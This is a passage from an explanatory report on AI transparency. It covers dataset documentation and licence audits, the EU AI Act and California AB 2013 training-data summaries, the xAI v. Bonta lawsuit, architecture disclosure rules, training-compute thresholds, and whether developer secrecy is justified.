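This is encouraging, but the groups were very small. If datasheets made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time. Boyd's datasheet was also unusually frank, acknowledging that the source of the photographs was mostly white and male. A developer with something to hide might leave such facts out. And when Boyd finally asked whether there were any ethical or legal problems, all 12 people without a datasheet could name one, so a manager who asked the same question might achieve much the same result.

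Boyd studied people who read a datasheet, while *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports interviews with 14 practitioners at one large technology company who answered a datasheet's questions themselves. They did not connect the questions with ethical issues, and often found it hard to give the information that someone new to the data would need. These findings cast doubt on the idea that writing a datasheet makes creators reflect, though the sample is too small and narrow to settle the question.

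### What dataset creators publish

Dataset cards on Hugging Face are similar to datasheets but shorter. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on the site as of 16 March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a file for a card, but 6,578 of the files were empty. The 7,433 datasets whose cards had content (30.9% of the total) accounted for 95.0% of downloads.

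Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. The high completion rate doesn't seem to extend far down the list, since most cards were incomplete when *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) collected them for the 10,000 most downloaded datasets that October.

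Creators can also get basic facts wrong. Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning experts, checked the licences of 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning language models. They traced each dataset through its paper, code and web pages to find the terms its creators had set. Hugging Face listed no licence for 1,289 of the datasets (69%), but the team found one for 894 of these.

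Where Hugging Face did show a licence, it was often wrong. The site listed 462 datasets as open to commercial use, but the auditors agreed about only 176. They found no licence for 164 and concluded that the other 122 were for non-commercial or academic use only. A vendor that relied on the label would have missed a restriction roughly one time in four. Some of these cases are debatable, because the auditors treated OpenAI's ban on using its models' output to build competing models as a non-commercial licence. The auditors suggest that contributors often mistook the licence for a project's code for the licence for its data.

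*A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024, journal version) reports licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. On Hugging Face, about three-quarters of the mismatches were missing licences rather than wrong ones.

Even a correct licence for a dataset may not reflect the terms of the material inside it. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024), a later audit by the same initiative, found that fewer than 33% of datasets had restrictive licences, while over 80% of the source content carried non-commercial restrictions. A creator can put a permissive licence on a collection of other people's work, so the vendor would have to check the sources too.

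More recent figures suggest gaps remain. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 3,338 datasets used in models and apps, and found that 34.7% had no README, the file that holds a dataset's card on Hugging Face. It also found that only 7.1% of the 1,922,385 models on the site listed their training datasets in the field provided. Some of the rest may list them elsewhere on the page, but a vendor with a well-documented set of learners' essays would often struggle to find out which models were trained on it.

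## Public summaries of training data required by EU and California law

Few developers name their training data by choice, but the EU and California now require them to publish a summary of it. The EU has a standard form, a regulator and large fines, while California has only a list of twelve topics and no penalty clause of its own. Developers have published many new documents under both laws, but the large developers' summaries are mostly too vague for a novelist or a school's vendor to act on.

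### The EU's rule

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the data used to train it. Developers who release a model under an open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, but not from this one. Every summary must follow the template written by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on these models. The template appears in the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (24 July 2025).

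The Commission mainly wants the summary to help copyright holders, and people whose personal data a developer has used, enforce their rights. It also expects companies that build on a model to use the summary to judge how diverse the data is, so they can guard against discrimination. The vendor in the marking case needs it for this second purpose.

The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models that were already on the EU market have until 2 August 2027, and they may leave gaps in the summary if they explain why they cannot recover the information. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rule with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

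The campaign group Open Future warned in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that these dates create a loophole, because a developer might present a new model as an update to an old one to claim the extra two years.

### What the form requires

The form begins by identifying the developer, the model, the date it entered the EU market and any earlier model it modifies. The developer then lists the types of data and a rough size for each. For text, the size bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The developer must also describe the languages in the data.

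The longest part covers sources, and the level of detail depends on where the data came from:

| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | A name and link for each "large" one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from copyright holders | Whether it used any, and whether this was text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
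| Websites it crawled | The names and behaviour of its crawlers, the collection dates, the types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it used conversations with the model or data from its other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | Which models generated it |
| Anything else, such as data labelled by people | A description in words |

A crawler is a program that automatically visits and copies web pages. Small and medium-sized companies can list fewer domains, the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower.

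The last part of the EU summary covers how the developer processed the data. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out, so the developer must explain how it respected opt-outs. It must also describe any steps it took to remove illegal content.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, so a developer never has to name more than 33 public text datasets. A developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens from public text datasets would have to name only those with more than 300 billion tokens. A dataset of 100,000 marked essays of 500 words each has about 67 million tokens, roughly 1/4,500 of that threshold, so the developer could cover it with a general phrase about its smaller datasets.

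The rule on domain names has a similar effect. A developer that crawled a million domains would have to list only 100,000 of them, and a novelist's personal website would probably not be included. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they crawled a particular domain.

A summary that met every requirement might still not answer the vendor's question about English learners. The developer has to mention the data's demographic characteristics only if that information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give, and "English" could be a complete answer to the question about languages. The section on user data would be more useful to the school district, which will want to know whether the developer trains on what pupils type.

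### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems and services that are available to the public in California and that a developer has released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. California's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve topics that the developer must cover on its website. Most of them overlap with the EU form:

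| Topic in AB 2013 | Closest part of the EU form |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets and of the main domains crawled |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | None |
| Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers | Size bands |
| Types of data points | Types of content |
| Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain | No direct question |
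| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Yes or no for licensed data |
| Whether the data includes personal information | No direct question, but a section on user data |
| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | None |
| Cleaning and other processing, and its purpose | Opt-outs and illegal content only |
| When the data was collected | Dates of crawling and of the latest data |
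| When the developer first used the datasets | None |
| Whether it used synthetic data | Yes or no, with the models that generated it |

Systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft are exempt, as are military and national security systems that only federal bodies can use.

The law firm Goodwin warns in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) that AB 2013 also seems to cover companies that materially change someone else's model, including by fine-tuning it. If the vendor fine-tuned the developer's model on marked essays and offered the result to the public, the vendor might have to publish a summary of those essays. The district could learn more about the marking from that summary than from a summary of the developer's trillions of tokens.

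AB 2013 is weak because it requires only a "high-level summary". Conventus Law notes that the statute does not define this phrase, has no compliance mechanism and makes no provision for trade secrets. A developer can argue that "licensed data from partners" is high-level enough, even though the statute's phrase "sources or owners" seems to require names.

### How researchers graded the EU summaries

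The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has tried to find and grade every summary published under the EU rule for general-purpose AI (GPAI). In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) divided the form into 242 metrics, each scored 1, 0.5 or 0.

The checks produce two grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness. The transparency grade covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade covers whether the summary's intended readers can find it and understand it well enough to act. For example, naming the developer counts towards transparency, and also towards usefulness if readers can trace the name to a particular organisation.

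*Development of a Quality Assessment Framework* (2026), the lab's account of its method, adds that each check has a weight from 1 to 25. With two checks weighted 25 and 1, a developer that passes only the second earns 1 point out of 26, or about 4%. A score of 95% or more earns an A+, 50% to 59% a C, and 40% to 49% a D+.

In January 2026 the researchers found only five documents to grade. Four were labelled as public summaries, and the fifth was a Microsoft file that loosely followed the form. By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the lab had found 39. The latest count, in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, is 80 summaries, of which it has graded 64. These are some of the grades:

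| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| Amazon, Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
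| DeepSeek, V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

Only 11 of the 64 summaries received a B or better for usefulness, and Adobe was the only large company among the publishers of those 11. Another 27 received a D+ or worse, including every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

These grades are judgements by Blankvoort and colleagues, not legal rulings, and the researchers chose the weights themselves. One of them scored each of the first five documents and another checked the scores, so the absence of recorded disagreements is weak evidence that an independent grader would agree. They also treated the form's optional fields as compulsory to reward developers who volunteer more, so a summary could satisfy the law and still lose marks.

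Readers may also learn little from a summary that gets a good grade. The image company Bria AI states that it trained Bria 3.2 only on licensed data, and the form requires very little information about such data. The company's summary still earned a B+ for transparency and an A for usefulness in the original study. Blankvoort and colleagues also assumed that developers' statements were true unless a summary contradicted itself.

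The lab lists another 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it could find none. They include Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and four of IBM's Granite models, even though IBM was among the highest scorers in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The number may be lower, because the Commission lets one summary cover several models if its contents would be identical for each, and the lab calls its list preliminary. For example, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab accepts that Sol might not need its own if it is based on Luna.

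### What the summaries leave out

The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the gaps behind the August grades. The most serious was that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the form requires the top 10% of domains. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab found that Anthropic's summary did not identify the domains it had scraped. If Anthropic did crawl Reddit, the site is so large that it almost certainly belonged on the list.

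Most developers also stated that they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, without giving the version. Common Crawl periodically releases a new version, with pages collected at a different time. A novelist who knew the version could search it for their own pages, but knowing only that a developer used Common Crawl is not much help. Some developers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers. A website owner needs a crawler's name to recognise and block it.

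Other answers were vague. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a technique to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. Blankvoort and colleagues found that Microsoft answered a question in the Phi-4 file about whether it had trained on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

Even a properly completed form may not distinguish one model from another. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard compared 11 models' summaries and found that every developer had ticked the box for public datasets. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, is in the same top band for amount of training text as GPT-5.5, and that band includes models trained on anything from 11 trillion to 100 trillion tokens.

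OpenAI has published summaries under both laws. The table sets its EU summary for GPT-5.5, as Maynard describes it, beside the California disclosure that Goodwin reviewed in January 2026:

| Subject | EU summary for GPT-5.5 | California disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and video, with more than 10 trillion tokens of text | Public information, non-public data from partners, data from users and human evaluators, and synthetic data |
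| User data | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Yes, unless users opt out |
| Copyright | No direct question on the form | Some data "may be protected by copyright" and some is in the public domain |
| Personal information | No direct question on the form | Possibly included, though OpenAI takes steps to reduce it |
| Websites crawled | None listed as of August | None listed, and no account of how OpenAI collects public data |

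The EU summary names products and gives a rough size for the training data, while the California one addresses copyright and personal information. But a novelist who read both would learn only that OpenAI may have used some copyrighted work, and the vendor would learn nothing about pupils' writing. Another objection, from Orr (2026) in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, is that such laws leave the practices and reasoning behind the datasets hidden.

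### How developers and the Commission responded

The large developers were slow to publish anything. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a January 2026 report by the news site Euractiv in which Google and OpenAI said they were still working out what the rule required. Mistral did not reply to the site. A month earlier, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had suggested that the companies were buying time, each waiting for another to publish the first full summary. This was a guess, but it fits the incentives, because nobody could be fined before August and the first company to name its sources would have revealed them to competitors and copyright lawyers.

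*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) points out that small open-source teams had completed the form, so well-funded companies could too. This is a good answer to complaints about the workload but a weaker one to complaints about disclosing secrets, because a team that already publishes its data reveals nothing new by summarising it. Of the first four developers, only the Swiss AI Initiative responded when the researchers behind the grades offered to discuss their findings. It accepted the problems identified in its summary and planned to fix them in the next one.

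By late August, OpenAI was telling reporters that it published training-data summaries to comply with the Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. It had spent the previous year giving advice and holding what WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) calls technical compliance dialogues. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until it sent the requests.

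Some of these requests were about security, following several incidents at AI companies, and others were about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they follow EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers who had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal questions about copyright. A company that doesn't answer can expect another request, then a fine for failing to respond. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying she is ready to take every step needed to make companies comply.

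The requests seem to have targeted missing summaries rather than vague ones. The AI Office can check whether a developer has completed the form correctly, but the Commission has ruled out checking whether particular works were in the data. The office might therefore never learn of an omitted source unless someone reported it. It has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers, so the vendor can report a summary that it can't use.

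### The trade-secret objection

Developers object that their choice of training data is a trade secret. Goodwin compares it to a secret recipe because companies spend heavily on finding, selecting and cleaning data, and a detailed list could help competitors copy the result.

Developers have reason to be concerned about disclosing some details. If a developer had found an obscure archive that greatly improved its model, naming the archive would give the discovery away. The proportions in which a developer mixes its sources may be worth even more. The Commission designed the EU form with this concern in mind, so developers don't have to give proportions, name the publishers that license data to them or identify private datasets that are not publicly known.

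The trade-secret objection is much weaker for the details developers have left out. A competitor learns little from knowing which version of Common Crawl they used, since anyone can download every version. A crawler's name is even harder to defend as a secret, because well-behaved crawlers identify themselves to every site they visit. Developers may also want to avoid liability, which Blankvoort and colleagues think is partly why companies became more secretive.

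### xAI v. Bonta

On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over the law. In January 2026 it asked a federal judge for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement against the company until the case ended. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), the company argued that the law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection and "gut the AI industry".

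xAI relies on three arguments from the US Constitution. One is that California is taking its property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and US courts have held that trade secrets can be property. A secret loses its value once it is public, so xAI argues that forcing it to publish amounts to taking the secret without payment. For this to succeed, a high-level summary would have to reveal something valuable. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures suggest that it need not, since neither company named a single dataset.

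Another argument is that the law compels speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak, but courts are more lenient about laws that require sellers to state facts about their products. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on whether a training-data summary is commercial speech. In July, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California's attorney general called the summaries "classic commercial speech" because they give consumers facts that help them choose between models. A supporting brief filed that month, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), argues that commercial speech includes more than offers to sell something.

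This argument weakens as the summaries get vaguer. A school vendor can't use them to choose between two models if both developers state only that their data "may be protected by copyright". But if California required enough detail to help buyers choose, xAI would have a stronger claim that it was losing trade secrets.

xAI's remaining argument is that the law is too vague for a company to know how to comply. The undefined phrase "high-level summary" gives this some support, although it also leaves developers a great deal of freedom.

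Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction in early March 2026. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide to the case by a policy group that supports the law, reports that the judge allowed xAI to bring the challenge but found that the company had not shown it was likely to succeed on any of its three arguments. CAIDP also stresses that the law demands little, since developers don't have to publish a model's weights or source code.

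xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The appeal concerns only the injunction, so a win would protect xAI while the lawsuit continued but would not by itself strike down AB 2013. The law remains in force while the appeal is pending.

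### AB 412, a stricter proposal

Another California bill, AB 412, introduced by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in 2025, would give copyright owners much more information. It would require developers to document the copyrighted works they knew they had used in training, and to tell copyright owners who asked whether their works were among them. In the five levels of data transparency, this is a membership query, the minimum the novelist needs.

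Opponents argue that compliance would be impossible. Copyright protects a text as soon as someone writes it down, without any registration, so almost every page in a web crawl contains protected work. No register lists all the owners, and many pages don't name their author.

This objection is strong against a duty to list every copyrighted work in trillions of tokens, but much weaker against a duty to answer requests. A novelist who asks about a book can supply the text, so the developer has to search for one work rather than identify the owners of millions. The search would cost money and could miss altered copies. A developer could not run it after deleting the training data, which the law could prevent by requiring developers to keep a copy.

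## Disclosing a model's architecture to regulators and builders

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to publish only one document, the training-data summary. It also requires two sets of documents that cover the model's architecture. One is for regulators, who have to ask for it, and the other is for downstream providers, such as the vendor in the marking case.

### What an architecture disclosure can contain

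A full disclosure would cover the design of the network and several closely related facts:

- Network type: almost all large language models are transformers, which process a text by calculating how much each token should affect the treatment of the others.
- Total and active parameters: a "dense" model uses all its parameters on every token, while a "mixture-of-experts" model such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses only some of them.
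- Context length: this is the largest amount of text the model can handle at once, so the vendor's instructions, the marking guide and the essay must all fit within it.
- Training stages: these are the steps of pretraining and post-training that produced the model.
- Numerical precision: a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, often 16, and using fewer saves memory but rounds the weights more coarsely.
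- Parent models: a developer may have made the model by fine-tuning, merging or imitating earlier ones, whose faults can carry over.

### What regulators and downstream providers receive

Point (a) of the law, as the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives it, requires developers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities. Point (b) requires them to give information to companies that intend to build on the model. *Annex XI* contains the minimum for authorities, and Annex XII of the EU AI Act contains the minimum for downstream providers:

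| Item | Annex XI: authorities, on request | Annex XII: downstream providers |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable systems | Yes | Yes |
| Use policy, release date, distribution and licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Types and format of input and output | Yes | Yes, with maximum sizes |
| Tools and instructions for building the model into a product | Yes | Yes |
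| How the model works with outside hardware and software, and software versions | No | Yes |
| Design of the model and its training, with reasons | Yes | No |
| Type, origin and curation of the data | Yes | Yes |
| Amount and main characteristics of the data, and checks for bias | Yes | No |
| Training compute and training time | Yes | No |
| Energy consumption | Yes | No |
| Detailed account of evaluations and adversarial testing | Only for models with systemic risk | No |

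Article 53 itself also requires the documents for authorities to include evaluation results for every model. It does not explicitly require these results in the documents for downstream providers, though those documents must give providers "a good understanding" of what the model can and cannot do.

The transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which a working group under Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani drafted in 2025, turns both annexes into a single Model Documentation Form. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, or show it in some other way. Beside each item, the form has boxes for three possible recipients. These are the items closest to architecture, with two others that matter in the marking case:

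| Item on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network type, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total parameters | To two significant figures | A size range | A size range |
| Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Models it modifies or fine-tunes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training stages and the reasons for them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
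| Training compute | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Hardware needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |
| Steps to detect bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |

For a model with 70 billion parameters, the AI Office could learn the exact figure, while a vendor would learn only that it is between 50 billion and 100 billion. The vendor might object that Annex XII requires the "number of parameters" rather than a range. The code does not rule out this objection, since it states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

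Neither annex mentions numerical precision or active parameters. The item on parent models covers modification and fine-tuning, but does not seem to cover a model trained to imitate another model's outputs. A developer could include any of these facts in its description of the design, but the vendor does not receive that description.

The pupil would probably care most about the steps to detect bias, which a developer describes in about 200 words. Only authorities can obtain that description, and they must request it. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and may ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. When the office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, Mätzler concluded that the office expected developers to have their documentation ready.

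Developers who sign the code promise to answer a downstream provider's request for further information, normally within 14 days, if the provider needs it to understand the model's relevant abilities and limits. So the vendor could ask whether anyone had tested the model on essays by second-language writers. But the developer could withhold details that it considers trade secrets, and the promise does not require it to run new tests.

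The form has no box for deployers, affected people or the public. The school district therefore has no right under Article 53 to see any of these documents, and the vendor may not be free to share them, because the Act requires recipients to keep what they obtain confidential. Separate rules govern what the vendor must tell the district about the finished tool. The code only encourages developers to consider publishing some of their documentation. Developers must keep old versions for ten years after a model goes on the market, so the developer may still hold a record of the model long after the pupil has left school.

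### The exemption for open-source models

Developers of open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documents, unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and how to use it. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to pay. All open-source developers still have to publish a training-data summary and have a copyright policy.

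The exemption makes sense for architecture, because anyone with the weights can count the parameters and see how the layers connect. It works less well for data. A vendor that builds on an exempt model loses its right to the Annex XII information on where the data came from and how the developer curated it, and the vendor cannot get that information from the weights.

### From parameters to legal thresholds

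Suppose that the closed model inside the marking tool is dense, with 70 billion parameters, and that its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A common way to estimate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, is to allow six operations per parameter per token. Running a token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The total is:

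6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

The developer can check its figure for training compute against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the number of seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 5,000 H100s would finish the training run in about a month. A regulator who doubted the developer's figures could do the same calculation.

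According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language and took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train normally counts as a general-purpose AI model. The model in the marking tool used 63 times that threshold. According to the Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on extra duties, such as adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents, although it can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests.

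The example, at 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, falls below this threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, but adding 30% would raise the total only to 8.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if the model is capable enough.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation should use active parameters. V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion pretraining tokens give about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, 3% below the EU threshold. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give a figure more than 30 times too high. The threshold also counts post-training compute, so V4-Pro may well be over it. If so, DeepSeek could not rely on the open-source exemption.

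Compute also determines whether a company that adapts a model takes on a developer's duties. The European Commission generally applies these duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, and they then cover only the changes. If the vendor fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model by training it once on 100,000 essays of 500 words, it would use about 1/75,000 of that threshold and remain a downstream provider.

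The number of parameters also helps a builder choose hardware. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, 70 billion parameters fill 140 GB, so the model needs at least two chips with 80 GB of memory each. At 4 bits, they fill 35 GB and fit on one chip. A vendor needs this information to run an open-weight model on its own computers, but not to use a closed model through an API. In the latter case, the vendor might still want to know if the developer lowered the precision after release.

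### Why these figures cannot settle the pupil's complaint

With all these figures, the vendor and the district would know roughly what the model cost to train and what it takes to run, but not how it marks second-language writers. Two models can have the same network type, size and training compute and still mark the same essay differently, because their behaviour depends on the values of the weights, which depend on the training data. A developer could fine-tune one copy of a model on marks from lenient teachers and another on marks from teachers who penalise every missing article, and the two copies would have identical architecture entries. Kucia and colleagues found that even the same weights can produce different marks when only the prompt changes.

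A model's architecture can occasionally explain a fault. If the vendor's instructions, the sample essays and the pupil's essay together exceeded the model's context length, the tool might have dropped the pupil's conclusion before marking. The vendor could check this quickly. But this fault would affect anyone who wrote a long essay, and answering the pupil's question about second-language writers would still require testing the tool on their work.

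### What developers have stopped publishing

Developers used to describe a model's architecture routinely in their research papers. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters, the number of layers and the amount of training text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described GPT-4 as a "Transformer-style" model pretrained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. The report gave no further details of the architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

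OpenAI's report on GPT-4 was nearly 100 pages long and gave a good deal of information about performance. One graph showed that OpenAI had used much smaller models, trained in the same way, to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would predict text. The company scaled the compute axis so that GPT-4's compute equalled 1, so readers could see that some of the small models had used less than a thousandth as much, but could not work out the actual amount for any of the models.

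Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the company kept technical details secret mainly to stop competitors from quickly copying its work. He expected safety to become an important reason later, as models grew more capable of harm. Two days later, Fortune (2023) reported that Walid Magdy, a fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, did not mind OpenAI withholding the details but thought it should rename itself "ClosedAI".

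OpenAI's later models came with what *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) calls a fragmented mixture of system cards, launch posts and model pages. The change is clearest when some of the best-known models are side by side:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Account of the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | Detailed |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | "Transformer-style" |
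| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active | 33 trillion | Detailed, with equations |

Some developers of very large models, such as DeepSeek, still publish these details. But developers that are open about size do not always disclose compute. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found that Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer disclosed how much data they had used, but only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for the final training run. The developers whose models probably used the most compute disclosed the least about it.

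Compute figures are still hardest to find for the most advanced models. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) looked at a timeline of the leading models and found that companies had not reported compute for any of them. Almost all the models from the past year lacked even a rough outside estimate.

Outside estimates can also be wrong by a factor of 30 or more, according to Bachler (2026), *AI leaders say they want transparency*. For the 70-billion-parameter example, a 30-fold error could put the estimate as low as 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> or as high as 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An outsider could not tell whether the model was far below the EU's systemic-risk threshold or above even California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

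### Whether the secrecy is justified

The competitive argument for secrecy is strongest for the details of a design. If a developer finds a way of connecting layers that halves the cost of training, publishing it gives every rival the same saving. Competitors learn much less from the number of parameters, although it still indicates how large a model they might need to match the result. Some copying may even benefit the public. Shen and colleagues suggest that openness about data could help new companies enter the market, and the same probably applies to architecture. Established developers have good reason to dislike the added competition, but that is hardly a reason for a government to protect their secrets.

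The safety argument against disclosure also depends on which detail is disclosed. A method that makes training cheaper could help someone build a dangerous model with fewer chips, and it can't be withdrawn once it is public. A figure for total compute might encourage rivals to spend more, but it would not show them how to reproduce the model.

Some people concerned about safety want far more openness. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, discusses Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China. Under the plan, anyone could see roughly what an AI researcher can see, including training code and architecture designs, and run the same experiments. The two governments could then discuss any work that alarmed them and perhaps ban it. The proposal makes sense only as part of such an agreement. If a single company published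 its designs when nobody could ban the dangerous ones, it would spread those along with the rest.

Regulators can get much of the information they need without making it public. The EU's form lets the AI Office learn a model's exact size and compute in confidence, which addresses most of the concern that disclosure would help competitors. No such arrangement existed when OpenAI first withheld GPT-4's size from the public. OpenAI said it would share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh secrecy against scientific value, but this let the company choose who those parties were.

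Confidential disclosure does not help independent researchers. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* argues that missing details make it harder to reproduce results, audit models and compare one generation with the next. For instance, if a new model scores better than its predecessor, a researcher who does not know how much compute each model used cannot tell whether the improvement came from a better method or from more compute.

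Bachler thinks this distinction matters for public policy too. Chips, power stations and data centres take years to build, so progress that depends on ever more compute may eventually slow. Progress from better methods faces fewer limits and could leave governments with little time to react.

Compute figures would also help people estimate a model's environmental impact. Shen and colleagues point out that outsiders can roughly estimate compute from the size of the dataset, but that this misses the many trial versions a developer trains and never releases. In the 2025 index, only IBM and Writer disclosed compute that included research and development.

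The case for keeping total parameters and training compute from the public looks weak, while the case for protecting new design methods is much stronger. Developers already have the compute figures because, as Ritchie notes, they need them for regulatory reporting. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for more openness in September 2026, and publishing the compute figures would take their companies little effort.

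One reader of Ritchie's article objected that companies would count operations in different ways, and that an operation on an old chip is not equivalent to one on a new chip. This is a fair reason not to read much into small differences between companies' figures. The EU already requires developers to document how they made their estimates, so they could publish the method with the figure.

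## Scoring how much developers disclose

Researchers from Stanford and other universities have published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. The Index covers training data, computing power and architecture, as well as company policies and usage figures. In the latest edition, from December 2025, the 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

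### How the Index works

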